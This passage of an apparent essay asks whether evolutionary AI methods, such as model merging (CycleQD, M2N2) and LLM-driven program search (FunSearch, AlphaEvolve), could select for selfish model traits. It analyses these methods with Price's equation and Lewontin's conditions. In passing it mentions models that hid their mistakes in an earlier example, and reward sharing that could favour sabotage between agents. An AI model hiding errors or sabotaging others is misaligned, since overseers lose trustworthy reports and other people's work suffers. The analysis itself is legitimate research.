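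O'Connor doubts that a single score can capture each of these dimensions. One population's fitness landscape may be moderately smooth throughout, while another's may be half flat and half rugged, and the two could have the same average smoothness. Computer programs resemble the second case, because a programmer can rename a variable with no effect, but one misplaced character can stop the program from running. Godfrey-Smith answers by using only rough grades, such as high, medium and low, and treating the space as an aid to thinking. Used that way, it can show which comparisons between AlphaEvolve and animals are weak, but it won't give a number for how Darwinian AlphaEvolve is.

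### Does directed variation disqualify a process?

Lewontin's list doesn't restrict where variation comes from. A few summaries of natural selection require variation to be random, including one Lewontin wrote with Joseph Fracchia in 1999, but Godfrey-Smith leaves the requirement out. Selection may still explain less of the improvement when variation is directed, because any improvement of offspring over their parents belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation. Progress could continue without selection if a language model improved every program it rewrote by the same amount, but if only one rewrite in a hundred helped, nearly all the progress would depend on discarding the rest.

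So directed variation does not disqualify a hybrid, and claim 2 of the objection, that training makes directed changes, is not enough by itself to show that selection is absent. Boudry and Friederich add that humans can direct both how variants are made and which ones are chosen, and they consider the second more consequential. A breeder who waits for random mutations can still get the desired animals by choosing which ones reproduce.

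### Random mutations that follow the gradient

Random mutation and gradient descent can move weights in the same direction on average. Suppose the taxi weight starts at 0.5, and a search randomly proposes raising or lowering it by 0.1, keeping the change only if the error does not rise. Half the time it proposes 0.6 and keeps it, and half the time it proposes 0.4 and stays at 0.5, so the weight rises by an average of 0.05 per trial. Gradient descent would also raise it. With many weights, a random change is mostly in directions that barely affect the error. Those parts cancel out over many trials, but the search keeps only changes that reduce the error, so the average move is in the direction that reduces it fastest, as in gradient descent.

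Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for neural networks of any design. Their procedure uses one network and adds random noise of typical size σ to every weight. If U is the error and ∇U its gradient, the average result depends on how strict the search is:

- If the search rejects every change that raises the error, the average move per trial is −(σ/√(2π)) × ∇U/|∇U|. This is a step of fixed length, about 0.4σ, directly downhill.
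- If the search accepts a change that raises the error by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means a stricter search, the average move is −(βσ²/2) × ∇U. This is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

They also tested the strict version on small networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, single runs wandered around the path of gradient descent, while the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, though the largest weights differed somewhat. In a network with 7,489 weights and eight hidden layers, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced.

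The result holds only if the mutations are small and the error is a fixed, smooth function of the weights. As the mutations grow, the average path departs from gradient descent, although the search can still learn until the mutations become very large. The match is between averages, so a single run may look quite different. Whitelam and colleagues also exclude more elaborate methods that change the layout of the network or let members of a population exchange information.

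Evolution strategies, which score noisy copies of a single parent, can estimate the gradient more directly. Copies of the taxi weight at 0.4 and 0.6 have errors of 27.04 and 23.04. The error falls by 4 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is −20, exactly the gradient at 0.5. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* casts doubt on whether the estimate is good enough to explain the method's success with large language models.

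Price's equation divides the change along these matching paths between selection and transmission in opposite ways. In the random search, adding a noisy copy of 0.5 creates a population of two and shifts its mean up or down by 0.05, depending on the noise. These shifts average zero. Removing the worse of the two then raises the mean by 0.05 in either case, so selection accounts for the entire average move. In gradient descent, transmission accounts for all of it. The path alone therefore does not show which process produced it, as with Nettle's singers.

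Claim 1, that gradient descent has no population, parentage or death, is therefore true but less reassuring than it sounds. Whitelam and colleagues conclude that, where the correspondence holds, both methods produce the same networks, which behave the same way on new data. A developer who replaced gradient descent with a search by small mutations and kept the same error function should, on average, get a model that is no more or less selfish. Claim 2 is weakened more, because individually random mutations can add up to directed change. Gradient descent still needs far less computation and is less noisy, but these are differences in efficiency.

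Most hybrids fall outside these conditions. Merging can jump between models whose weights are far apart, a computer program has no gradient to follow, and archives let candidates influence one another. The theorem does not show that such systems behave like gradient descent, or that they are more dangerous. It also does not support or weaken claims 3 and 4, which are about what training rewards, because it compares two methods that minimise the same error.

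### Four questions for any system

Gardner breaks every case of selection down into a unit, the population it belongs to, a trait, and the measure of success that drives the change. For AI systems, four practical questions cover most of this.

1. **What varies?** It may be weights, merge recipes, programs or agents. Selection can change a trait only if the candidates differ in it. When a search evolves programs and uses one unchanging language model to write them, the selection term for that model's own dispositions is zero.
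2. **What is inherited?** Offspring may take over their parents' weights or just a few lines of code. It also matters whether the copying step alters them in a consistent direction, as honesty training did in the example with four models, because that change belongs to transmission.
3. **What is culled?** A search may remove individual agents, whole teams or nothing at all. If low-scoring candidates stay in the archive and can still become parents, selection is weaker. If their removal depends mostly on luck in a noisy test, it will not reliably favour any trait.
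4. **Who sets the criterion?** An engineer may write the score, customers may decide by what they buy, or candidates may simply persist. Price's equation does not contain this answer, so it has to come from looking at the system itself.

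## Evidence from working systems: evolutionary merging of model weights

Some merging systems keep the same parent models throughout and search only for the best way to mix them. In others, a merged model that scores well becomes a parent itself, and its offspring may become parents too. Selection can change a model's character more in the second kind of system, so this difference matters more to the argument about selfishness than any benchmark score.

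### How merging combines weights

Suppose a base model has only two weights, (2, 2). One developer fine-tunes it on mathematics, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, and gets (4, 3). Another fine-tunes the same base on Japanese text and gets (3, 4). The simplest merge averages the two models weight by weight and gives (3.5, 3.5). A merge can also favor one model. Mixing 80% of the mathematics model with 20% of the Japanese model gives (3.8, 3.2).

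Spherical interpolation treats each model as an arrow from zero and rotates one arrow towards the other without shortening it. Both parents here have length 5. Their plain average has length 4.95, while their spherical midpoint, (3.54, 3.54), has length 5. The correction is tiny for parents this similar, but the average of two equally long arrows at right angles is only 71% as long as either arrow.

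Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the base from each model gives its task vector, which is (2, 1) for mathematics and (1, 2) for Japanese. Adding half of each vector to the base gives the plain average again. Adding both vectors in full gives (5, 5), which is further from the base than either parent.

Task vectors can conflict. If the Japanese training had lowered the first weight from 2 to 1, adding both task vectors would cancel half of the mathematics model's change to that weight. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* describes two remedies. TIES discards the smallest changes, then averages only the changes in the dominant direction for each weight. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes nine tenths, it multiplies the rest by ten.

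Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), shows that a task vector approximates a gradient under standard assumptions. For a single step of gradient descent, this follows directly from the update rule. Merging therefore adds up the results of several gradient-descent runs and uses no other material.

### Why the parents need a common base

Two networks can produce the same outputs with their internal units in a different order. Suppose a taxi-fare network has one unit that carries the distance and another that carries the time, and it calculates the fare at 2 dollars per kilometre plus 0.50 per minute. A second network uses the same rates but has the two units swapped. Both give a fare of 30 dollars for a ride of 10 kilometres and 20 minutes. If we average their weights, each unit carries half the distance plus half the time, and the merged network gives a fare of 37.50 dollars.

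A network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L such orderings, so two networks trained from separate random starts will almost never share the same one. Fine-tuning from a common base mostly avoids the problem, because each unit keeps roughly the role it had in the base. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* calls a shared starting point the most important condition for merging. It also shows that if d is the distance between two parents and K measures how sharply the slope of the error can change, the error of their average exceeds the parents' mean error by at most K × d²/8, so doubling the distance quadruples this limit.

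### A search over recipes, with fixed parents

Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI released their merging method in March 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in January 2025. They merged Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, with WizardMath and Abel, two English models for mathematics. All three have 7 billion weights and descend from the same base model, Mistral 7B. The final test was 250 school mathematics problems in Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

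For the search itself, Akiba and colleagues used 1,069 other problems. They translated these from the test portion of an English collection, because the mathematics models had already trained on the rest of it. The search for mixing proportions then went as follows:

1. A recipe consists of six numbers. For each parent, one number sets how strongly its task vector counts, and the other sets what share of its changes to keep.
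2. CMA-ES begins with a bell-shaped cloud of possible recipes, centred on 0.5 for every number, and draws nine recipes from it.
3. The program builds a merged model from each recipe and scores it on the 1,069 problems.
4. CMA-ES moves the centre of the cloud towards the better recipes and stretches the cloud in the directions where they lay. It then draws nine more.

The search stopped after 1,000 recipes, or about 111 rounds, and the best-scoring recipe produced the final model. Scoring takes most of the computation, since the 1,000 models answered more than a million questions in total. A later method in Crisostomi's thesis reduces this computation by a factor of up to 50 by estimating each model's score statistically.

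A separate search looked for routes through the layers of two parent models, each with 32 layers. Allowing any 60-step route through the 64 layers would give about 10^109 possibilities. Akiba and colleagues instead laid out the 64 layers in order, repeated the sequence three times, and let the search switch each of the 192 slots on or off, which leaves about 10^58 possibilities. The search also evolved scaling factors, because a layer may receive input unlike any it received in training. CMA-ES ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates.

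| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese score |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merge of all three with standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best result from fine-tuning one parent on the search problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved mixing proportions | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved route through Abel and Shisa Gamma | 36.4 | 53.2 |
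| Evolved mix, then evolved route | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The merge with standard settings, which combined TIES and DARE, beat the best parent by 5.2 points, and searching for better proportions added another 16.8. The search therefore accounted for more of the gain than merging itself, at least compared with that one set of standard settings. It also found proportions a person might not have tried. The three parents' task vectors counted about equally, but their coefficients added up to nearly 2, so the final model amplifies what its parents learned. The combined method's 3.2-point advantage over mixing alone is less certain, because it amounts to only eight problems.

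Selection can evidently raise or lower a trait that it doesn't reward. The search rewarded only mathematics in Japanese, but general Japanese scores changed too. The model with evolved proportions scored higher than all three parents, while the model with the evolved route scored lower than all three.

The mixing search used the same three parent models throughout. The program built and scored each merged model but never used one as a parent. Later recipes resembled the good earlier ones only because the good ones had shifted the distribution from which the program drew new recipes, and that distribution was what carried over from one round to the next. This satisfies Lewontin's conditions loosely at best. It does poorly on Godfrey-Smith's test for reproduction, under which particular earlier individuals must be mainly responsible for each new one. Because the parents never changed, nothing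 could accumulate in the models themselves. The one exception is the model that scored 55.2, which came from two successive merges because the researchers themselves took the winner of the mixing search and used it as a parent in the routing search.

Automerger, an experiment from about the same time, had longer lineages. It merged pairs of models picked at random from the top 20 of a public leaderboard, and any offspring that reached the top 20 could become a parent. Akiba and colleagues predicted that its models would become too closely fitted to the leaderboard's tests.

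### CycleQD: merged models as parents

In CycleQD, another Sakana AI system, merged models reproduce as part of the algorithm. Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*. They first fine-tuned three expert models with 8 billion weights each from a common base, one for coding, one for database queries and one for operating-system commands. The system stores its models in three grids. In one grid, a model's position depends on its database and operating-system skills, and each cell keeps only the best coder. The other two grids select for database skill and operating-system skill instead, and the remaining two skills determine a model's position.

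In each generation, CycleQD draws two parents, favouring models that do well at all three skills, and merges their task vectors in random proportions. It then mutates the child, tests it and considers it for a place in every grid. The child is added to a cell if the cell is empty or if the child outperforms the model already there. The process ran for 1,200 generations.

A child can replace only a model with similar skills, so a model that is mediocre at coding can last a long time if no other has its mix of abilities. Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* compares the cells to ecological niches. The comparison is loose, because a species that occupies a niche usually holds it against invaders, while in CycleQD a newcomer that scores slightly higher replaces the occupant at once.

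Many generations of plain merging add less than one might expect, because a single merge of the original experts could produce any descendant directly. If a model that is half A and half B is merged equally with C, the result is 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. Even after a thousand generations, the shares of A, B and C fully describe any descendant.

Mutation takes CycleQD's models beyond this range. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the changes in each block of weights into independent components, then randomly strengthens or weakens each one. Without mutation, the final model averaged 49.4 on the three skills. Adding random noise to the weights lowered this to 48.5, while the SVD method raised it to 51.7. Choosing better parents then brought it to 52.4. The best expert averaged 45.6, and a model fine-tuned on all the data together averaged 47.0.

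A conventional evolutionary algorithm that only searched for the best proportions of the three fixed experts scored 51.6. CycleQD scored 0.8 points higher after hundreds of generations of models, a small gain that casts some doubt on the idea that breeding matters.

### M2N2: competition for problems and choice of mates

Among these systems, M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches) imitates natural selection most fully. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) tested it by merging WizardMath, in an earlier version than the one Akiba's team used, with AgentEvol, a model with the same base that can shop on a simulated website. Random merges of the two filled an archive of 15 models. The system then made one child at a time, and each child replaced the worst model in the archive only if it performed better.

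To make a child, M2N2 lines up the parents' weights in order and cuts the list at a random point. The mixing ratio reverses at the cut, for example from 80:20 to 20:80. The next merge cuts somewhere else, so a model with many ancestors can have many segments, each with its own proportions. Unlike with CycleQD's plain weighted sums, describing a descendant takes more numbers with every generation, and selection has more variation to act on.

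Members of the archive share the reward for each problem:

fitness of a model = Σ s × c / z

The sum runs over all problems. For each one, s is the model's own score, z is the total score of everyone in the archive, and c is the amount of reward available, which is 1 if answers are simply right or wrong. (The actual formula adds a tiny number to z to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose an archive has five models. Four solve only problems 1, 2 and 3, and the fifth solves only problem 4. Each of the four scores 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, while the fifth scores 1. The fifth model therefore ranks first, although it would rank last on plain accuracy.

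The system picks the first parent according to fitness and the second according to how well it makes up for the first one's weaknesses:

attraction of B to A = Σ (c / z) × max(score of B − score of A, 0)

If A is one of the four similar models, the other three have an attraction of 0 and the fifth has an attraction of 1. The system therefore tends to mate models with different strengths.

Sharing rewards can favor selfishness, because a model earns more when other models fail at a problem it solves. If one of the four models stopped solving problem 1, each remaining solver's share would rise from 1/4 to 1/3. Models in M2N2 can't make each other fail, because each answers alone, but the same formula would reward sabotage among agents that work together.

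Abrantes and colleagues gave every search method 1,000 evaluations and used spherical interpolation for all merges. They averaged the merged models' scores over three runs.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (parent) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol (parent) | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without mate choice | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
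| M2N2 without the split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| MAP-Elites, the grid method that CycleQD adapts | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES on fixed parents | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The plain genetic algorithm, which merges models but has no shared rewards or mate choice, beat CMA-ES by 11 points. M2N2's extra features added only another 3.4. This looks like better evidence for breeding than CycleQD provides. But CMA-ES also had to use one mixing ratio per layer, and Abrantes and colleagues suspect that these fixed boundaries held it back, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using merged models as parents.

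M2N2's successful merge is also a compromise, because the resulting model keeps nearly all of one parent's shopping skill but loses almost half of the other's mathematical skill. Removing mate choice lowered the score by 0.45 points, less than the variation between runs, although it is described as crucial in the paper. Mate choice helped more clearly when the researchers merged small classifiers of handwritten digits in a separate test.

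The plain genetic algorithm failed because its whole archive collapsed onto a single solution. Merging tends to cause this because it blends the parents' weights. If every child were the exact average of two parents drawn at random, the variance of each weight would halve in every generation. Blending can also dilute skills that few parents have. The selection term in Price's equation shrinks with the variance, so a population of near-identical models stops evolving no matter how strict the selection is. Sharing rewards slows the collapse by protecting models that solve problems the others cannot.

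### Mutation in large models

M2N2 used random mutation when it evolved the digit classifiers from scratch, but not on the language models. Abrantes and colleagues left mutation out for the language models because, they write, it does not work well on large models. CycleQD's poor result with random noise supports this claim, as does the general ineffectiveness of random changes to billions of weights.

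Later work shows this is too pessimistic. *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, which appeared two months after M2N2, succeeded with random noise on language models of this size. Its method pools many noisy copies, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single lucky mutation.

In *Model Merging to Evolution*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with merging. They merged ten experts built on a model with 2 billion weights, then improved the result over ten rounds, each with ten noisy copies. On DROP, a reading test that requires reasoning, the final model scored 37.0, compared with 22.6 for a weighted average of the experts. A good merge was a much better starting point for the noise search than the best single expert, which led to a score of only 29.8.

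The final model also correctly answered 14% of the science-test questions that all ten experts had got wrong. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, since the test is multiple-choice. Still, the noise from mutation can move a model outside the range of mixtures of its parents, whereas selection without mutation can only recombine what gradient descent put into them.

### A trait that no one scores

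Abrantes and colleagues end with a conjecture that they did not test. Models whose weights have drifted too far apart produce broken offspring when merged, so a model that drifts away from the rest of its population would leave no viable descendants, however high its own score. They expect strong pressure on models that evolve together to stay compatible, and suggest that a population might split into species that merge only among themselves.

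The idea is plausible because models seem to differ in how well they merge. Kuroki and colleagues also used CycleQD on six pairs of image models and found a correlation of 0.83 between the similarity of two parents and the quality of their merge. Crisostomi distinguishes a model's skill at a task from its suitability for merging, so a model that scores well could still be a poor parent.

The conjecture bears on the claim that nothing in training rewards a model for surviving or being copied. When a developer trains a single network, how well it would serve as a parent doesn't affect what happens to it. In a breeding population, anything that helps a model leave surviving offspring will tend to spread, whether or not developers test for it. Staying mergeable is harmless in itself, but it would be blind selection inside a process that engineers guide.

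M2N2's experiments with language models would be a poor place to look for it. Every member of that archive is a blend of the same two models, with no mutation, so the members can't diverge much and selection has little variation to act on. A proper test would need mutation or further training between merges, and a record of which pairings failed.

### Learned proposals and evolving tasks

Two systems from 2026 automate parts of the process that earlier systems left to chance or to people. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces random changes to recipes with proposals from small neural networks. It sorts all the recipes it has tried into winners (the top 30%) and losers, then uses gradient descent to train one network to turn losing recipes into winning ones and another to turn winners back into losers. A recipe that goes through both networks should come back roughly unchanged,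 which discourages the first network from producing the same recipe for every input. Gradient descent is now part of the mutation operator, though it adjusts the proposing networks and not the language models.

After each round, the best merged models replace the original experts, and the search starts again from them. Leaving out this step lowered scores on some of the harder tests. But the lineages are short, since several of the experiments ran only two rounds. The gains are also uneven. When Jiang and colleagues merged ten experts into a single model for eight tests, it averaged 0.380, which was above CMA-ES at 0.375 but below their best-single-expert baseline at 0.405.

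The other system, AC/DC, evolves the tests as well as the models. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) keep one archive of models and another of tasks. The models reproduce by merging and mutation, much as in CycleQD. A fixed large language model writes new tasks by altering old ones, making them harder or easier depending on how many current models can solve them. One filter removes models that produce gibberish, and another rejects tasks that no model can solve. The system keeps the best model and then favours models whose successes differ most from those of better models.

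The main result counts a question as solved if any model in a group gets it right. Groups of eight evolved models beat a single much larger model by an average of 10.2 percentage points on this measure, but the group gets eight attempts to the large model's one. The group's advantage falls to 2.0 points in a fairer comparison, against one ordinary small model asked the same question eight times. When the group had to settle on a single answer, it did about as well as the large model. Evolving the tasks seems to help, since groups of eight scored 3.6 points higher with evolved tasks than with a fixed set of machine-written ones.

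AC/DC also selected for brevity, which its designers had not put in the score. It cut off every answer at 512 tokens (word fragments), so long-winded models failed tasks they might otherwise have solved. From reading sample answers, Dai and colleagues think the evolved models became more concise. The side effect was useful in this case, but ordinary training with the same limit could also have produced it, so it is a warning about fitness criteria in general more than about evolution.

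### The four questions applied

| System | What varies | What offspring inherit | What the search removes | Who sets the criterion | Where gradient descent comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's recipe search | Recipes | Nothing directly; good recipes shift the cloud | Every merged model except the best | Researchers | Training the fixed parents |
| CycleQD | Merged models | A blend of two task vectors, with components rescaled | The weaker of two models in a cell | Researchers | Training the first experts |
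| M2N2 | Merged models | Blended segments of both parents' weights | The lowest scorer in the archive | Researchers choose the problems; rivals affect the reward | Training the first parents |
| EvoGM | Recipes and, between rounds, experts | Altered recipes; merged weights | Low-scoring recipes; old experts after each round | Researchers | Training the first experts and the networks that propose recipes |
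| AC/DC | Merged models and tasks | Blended weights with mutations; altered task texts | Gibberish, models too like better ones, impossible tasks | A fixed language model, within researchers' rules | Training the first parents and the model that writes tasks |

Lewontin's conditions clearly hold for the models themselves in CycleQD, M2N2 and AC/DC, so the claim that AI development has no population, parentage or death is false for these three systems. However, none of the five systems uses gradient descent to retrain offspring before they reproduce. In the earlier example with four models that hid their mistakes, honesty training after copying worked against selection. These systems have no comparable step, so a merged model keeps whatever dispositions the merge gives it. Jiang and colleagues warn that these may include biases and unsafe behaviour from the original models.

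Their experiments also give limited evidence of how selection affects a trait closer to character than coding or arithmetic. One of their eight tests was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The base model scored 0.425. The merged model scored 0.441 when the search selected recipes for that test alone, but 0.397 when it had to balance all eight tests. These changes are in the direction the breeding analogy predicts, because the trait improved only when it didn't have to compete with other goals. However, the differences are small enough to be partly chance, and repeating a popular myth is very different from deceiving a user.

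## Evidence from working systems: evolution of programs written by language models

Unlike CycleQD and M2N2, which evolve language models, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve computer programs written by a language model that stays the same throughout. These two systems have produced the most widely known results of any hybrid, including new mathematics. It is less clear that the results are due to selection, because the language model already tends to propose changes that might improve a program.

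### One program's path through FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested FunSearch on the cap set problem, among others. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2 there are nine lists, and the largest cap sets have four members, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 02 breaks the rule because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 0 in the first position and 3 in the second. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists and far too many possible collections to check. In 2023 mathematicians knew the maximum size only up to n = 6.

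The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. This fixed part, the skeleton, goes through the lists from highest to lowest priority and adds each one that does not break the rule. Only the function that sets the priorities evolves. It starts as one line that gives every list a priority of 0. If the skeleton then goes through the lists in counting order, it keeps exactly those without a 2, which gives 2^8 = 256 lists for n = 8.

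A new priority function is born and may die as follows (the scores are invented):

1. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands. It picks one at random and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores. Suppose these two build cap sets of 400 and 432 lists.
2. A prompt shows both functions to the language model, the worse one as version 0 and the better one as version 1, followed by the first line of a version 2. The model, Google's Codey, writes the rest of version 2.
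3. An evaluator runs version 2 inside the skeleton. If the function crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, the evaluator discards it. Suppose it builds a valid cap set of 448 lists.
4. The function joins its parents' island with a score of 448 and can now become a parent itself.
5. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best function and wipes the worse half. If 448 is the best score on this island and most other islands have reached 464, the function disappears along with everything else there. Each wiped island restarts with a copy of the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island.

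In the first step, the chance of drawing a function with score s is proportional to e^(s/T), where the "temperature" T sets how lenient selection is. A function that scores 10 points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent at T = 10, and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 5. The temperature falls as an island fills up and then jumps back, so each island alternates between lenient and strict selection. Among functions with the same scores, FunSearch is more likely to choose shorter ones.

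A poor but valid function can therefore stay on its island for hours and leave few offspring. Most culling removes whole islands, which makes it a form of group selection. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think of each island as a small experiment that may get stuck, and ending a stuck one frees computing time for the others.

### What FunSearch found, and which parts mattered

For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, when the largest known had 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. A second search looked for "admissible sets", which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. It raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the new bound is still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

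The researchers helped produce the second result. When they read an early evolved function, they noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the positions within a group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made much larger sets feasible. This is much like an animal breeder spotting a useful trait and then breeding only from animals that have it.

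The researchers ran an ablation experiment, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports five runs of each version, all searching for one particular admissible set with 3,003 members.

| Version | Runs that found the whole set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One parent in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
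| One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time, keeping the best result | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

The difference between 2 of 5 and 0 of 5 could easily be luck. The average size of the sets is more informative, and it fell most when the researchers removed the skeleton or the evolution. With a single island, FunSearch still found large sets.

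In another test, the researchers replaced the language model with random edits. They wrote the rules for these edits by hand and tuned them so that the edits could in principle reproduce FunSearch's best programs. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 members of the whole set, whereas the full system needed about two million programs to complete it. The random version still did better than the researchers expected, and they credit this to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop.

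### AlphaEvolve: larger edits and fewer attempts

FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and typically needs only thousands of samples because it uses much stronger models. In 2025 it used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer but better ones.

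Google DeepMind illustrates the process with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the current program, which reaches 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier one that reached 79.6%. The language model outputs a comment that a network with only three blocks of layers is too simple, followed by proposed edits. Each edit quotes the lines to remove and gives their replacements. One edit raises the number of blocks to six, and another changes the training method. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the current program, and all other lines pass to the child unchanged. Inheritance is therefore more exact than in FunSearch, where the model generates each new function in full from a prompt containing its parents.

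AlphaEvolve then runs the child program through a series of tests, starting with the easy ones so that it can reject bad programs with little computation. It can track several scores at once, which often improves the results even when only one score matters. Google DeepMind suspects that programs which are good at different things give the language model more varied examples to learn from. A separate model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. The archive combines islands with a grid similar to CycleQD's, and the instructions in the prompts evolve in a separate database.

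The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or tables of numbers, which takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Cutting each 4×4 matrix into quarters and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's procedure was the first improvement in this setting for 56 years.

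AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradient descent to search for such procedures, rather than evolving the procedure itself. It changed the program's starting values, its error function and the noise it adds during the search. Selection acts on candidate programs that each run gradient descent, much as evolution shapes how animals learn during their lives. Offspring inherit the improved program and start the search for a procedure from scratch.

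For many other problems, Google DeepMind also let results accumulate. Each new program received the best solution earlier programs had found and had, for example, 1,000 seconds to improve it. Pope's complaint that evolution discards what each generation has learned does not apply to this design. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

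The method has since become cheap. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to fill grids with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. They determined the exact maximum for three grid sizes, including 116 ones in an 11×21 grid, and spent at most about 30 dollars on each size.

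### Is selection doing the work?

Google DeepMind also tested a version of the system without evolution, in which the language model received the same initial program every time. It did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Versions that lacked the larger language model, the background information in the prompt, the evolving instructions or the freedom to change the whole file also did worse. Google DeepMind published these results as curves averaged over three runs and described every component as making a significant difference.

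Such ablations take earlier programs out of the prompt, which both stops improvements from accumulating and removes the population from which parents are chosen. A system that always tries to improve the single best program so far would still accumulate improvements, but without a population.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes such a system, built in about 400 lines of code. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 reads the current champion program, its scores and the last 12 ideas, then writes a complete replacement. The replacement becomes champion only if it scores higher. The task was to fit a given number of circles of any size into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. For $27.72, the system beat the published records for ten numbers of circles, all between 101 and 114.

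Evolution contributed little to those records. Sander's table shows that the simple starting program had already beaten all ten before the language model changed it. The final packings exceed the old records by a combined 2.59, while the 14 rounds of rewriting raised the total over all twelve targets by 0.59, from 59.39 to 59.98. Nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost about 5 dollars.

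The log of those 14 rounds also roughly shows how much culling contributed. Eight rewrites became champion, five lost to the champion, and one round produced no code. The five losers scored within about 0.01 of the program they failed to replace, so keeping them would have lowered the score very little. In Price's terms, most of the improvement came from transmission rather than selection, because the typical rewrite was better than its parent or about as good. The process still meets Lewontin's conditions, but only minimally, with a population of two in each round.

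A broader comparison, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested purpose-built evolutionary systems against simpler searches on the same budget, and in every setting at least one simple method did as well or better. Taking the best of several baselines somewhat overstates their performance, and the paper also counts them as a basic form of code evolution. Its result therefore casts more doubt on the value of elaborate populations than on selection itself. For mathematical bounds, how people had set up the space of possible programs mattered more than the search method.

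*The Little Scientist* (2026) uses no population. Its agent predicts why a change should help, tests the prediction and studies each failure before trying again. It reached a top-ranked result on its benchmark with 2,100 calls to a language model, which the paper contrasts with FunSearch's two million programs. The problems and the models differ, so the comparison is little evidence of which search is better. By contrast, *LEVI* (2026) argues that a stronger search architecture can substitute for a larger language model.

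The best evidence for keeping a large population comes from longer runs with a weaker model. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve with a language model of 1.5 billion weights and archives that held up to 70, 1,000 or 10,000 programs. The smallest archive could progress faster until the search had generated about 20,000 programs, because its best programs became parents more often. After that it hardly improved, while the larger archives kept improving.

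Strict selection reduces variety. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining*, measured this in a system that evolves formulas for predicting share returns. When they gave small lineages extra chances to reproduce, lineage diversity, measured as entropy, rose from 0.405 to 2.154. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from 1.5 equally large lineages to 8.6.

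A strong model on a short run may therefore need little more than the best program so far and a way to reject failures, while a weak model on a long run seems to need a population of programs. If so, selection will matter less in these systems as language models improve, unless developers also use them on harder problems, where good rewrites are rare.

### A mutation operator with outside knowledge

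Unlike random mutation, a language model can use knowledge of the problem when it changes a program. In Sander's fourth round, the model suggested starting from a hexagonal pattern, which no earlier program in the run had used. A person would recognise this as a sensible way to pack circles, and the model had presumably learned it from human writing. Liang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoMaestro* that a language model's edits are deliberate and come with reasons. Offspring therefore inherit from their parents but also draw on a large body of human writing outside the lineage.

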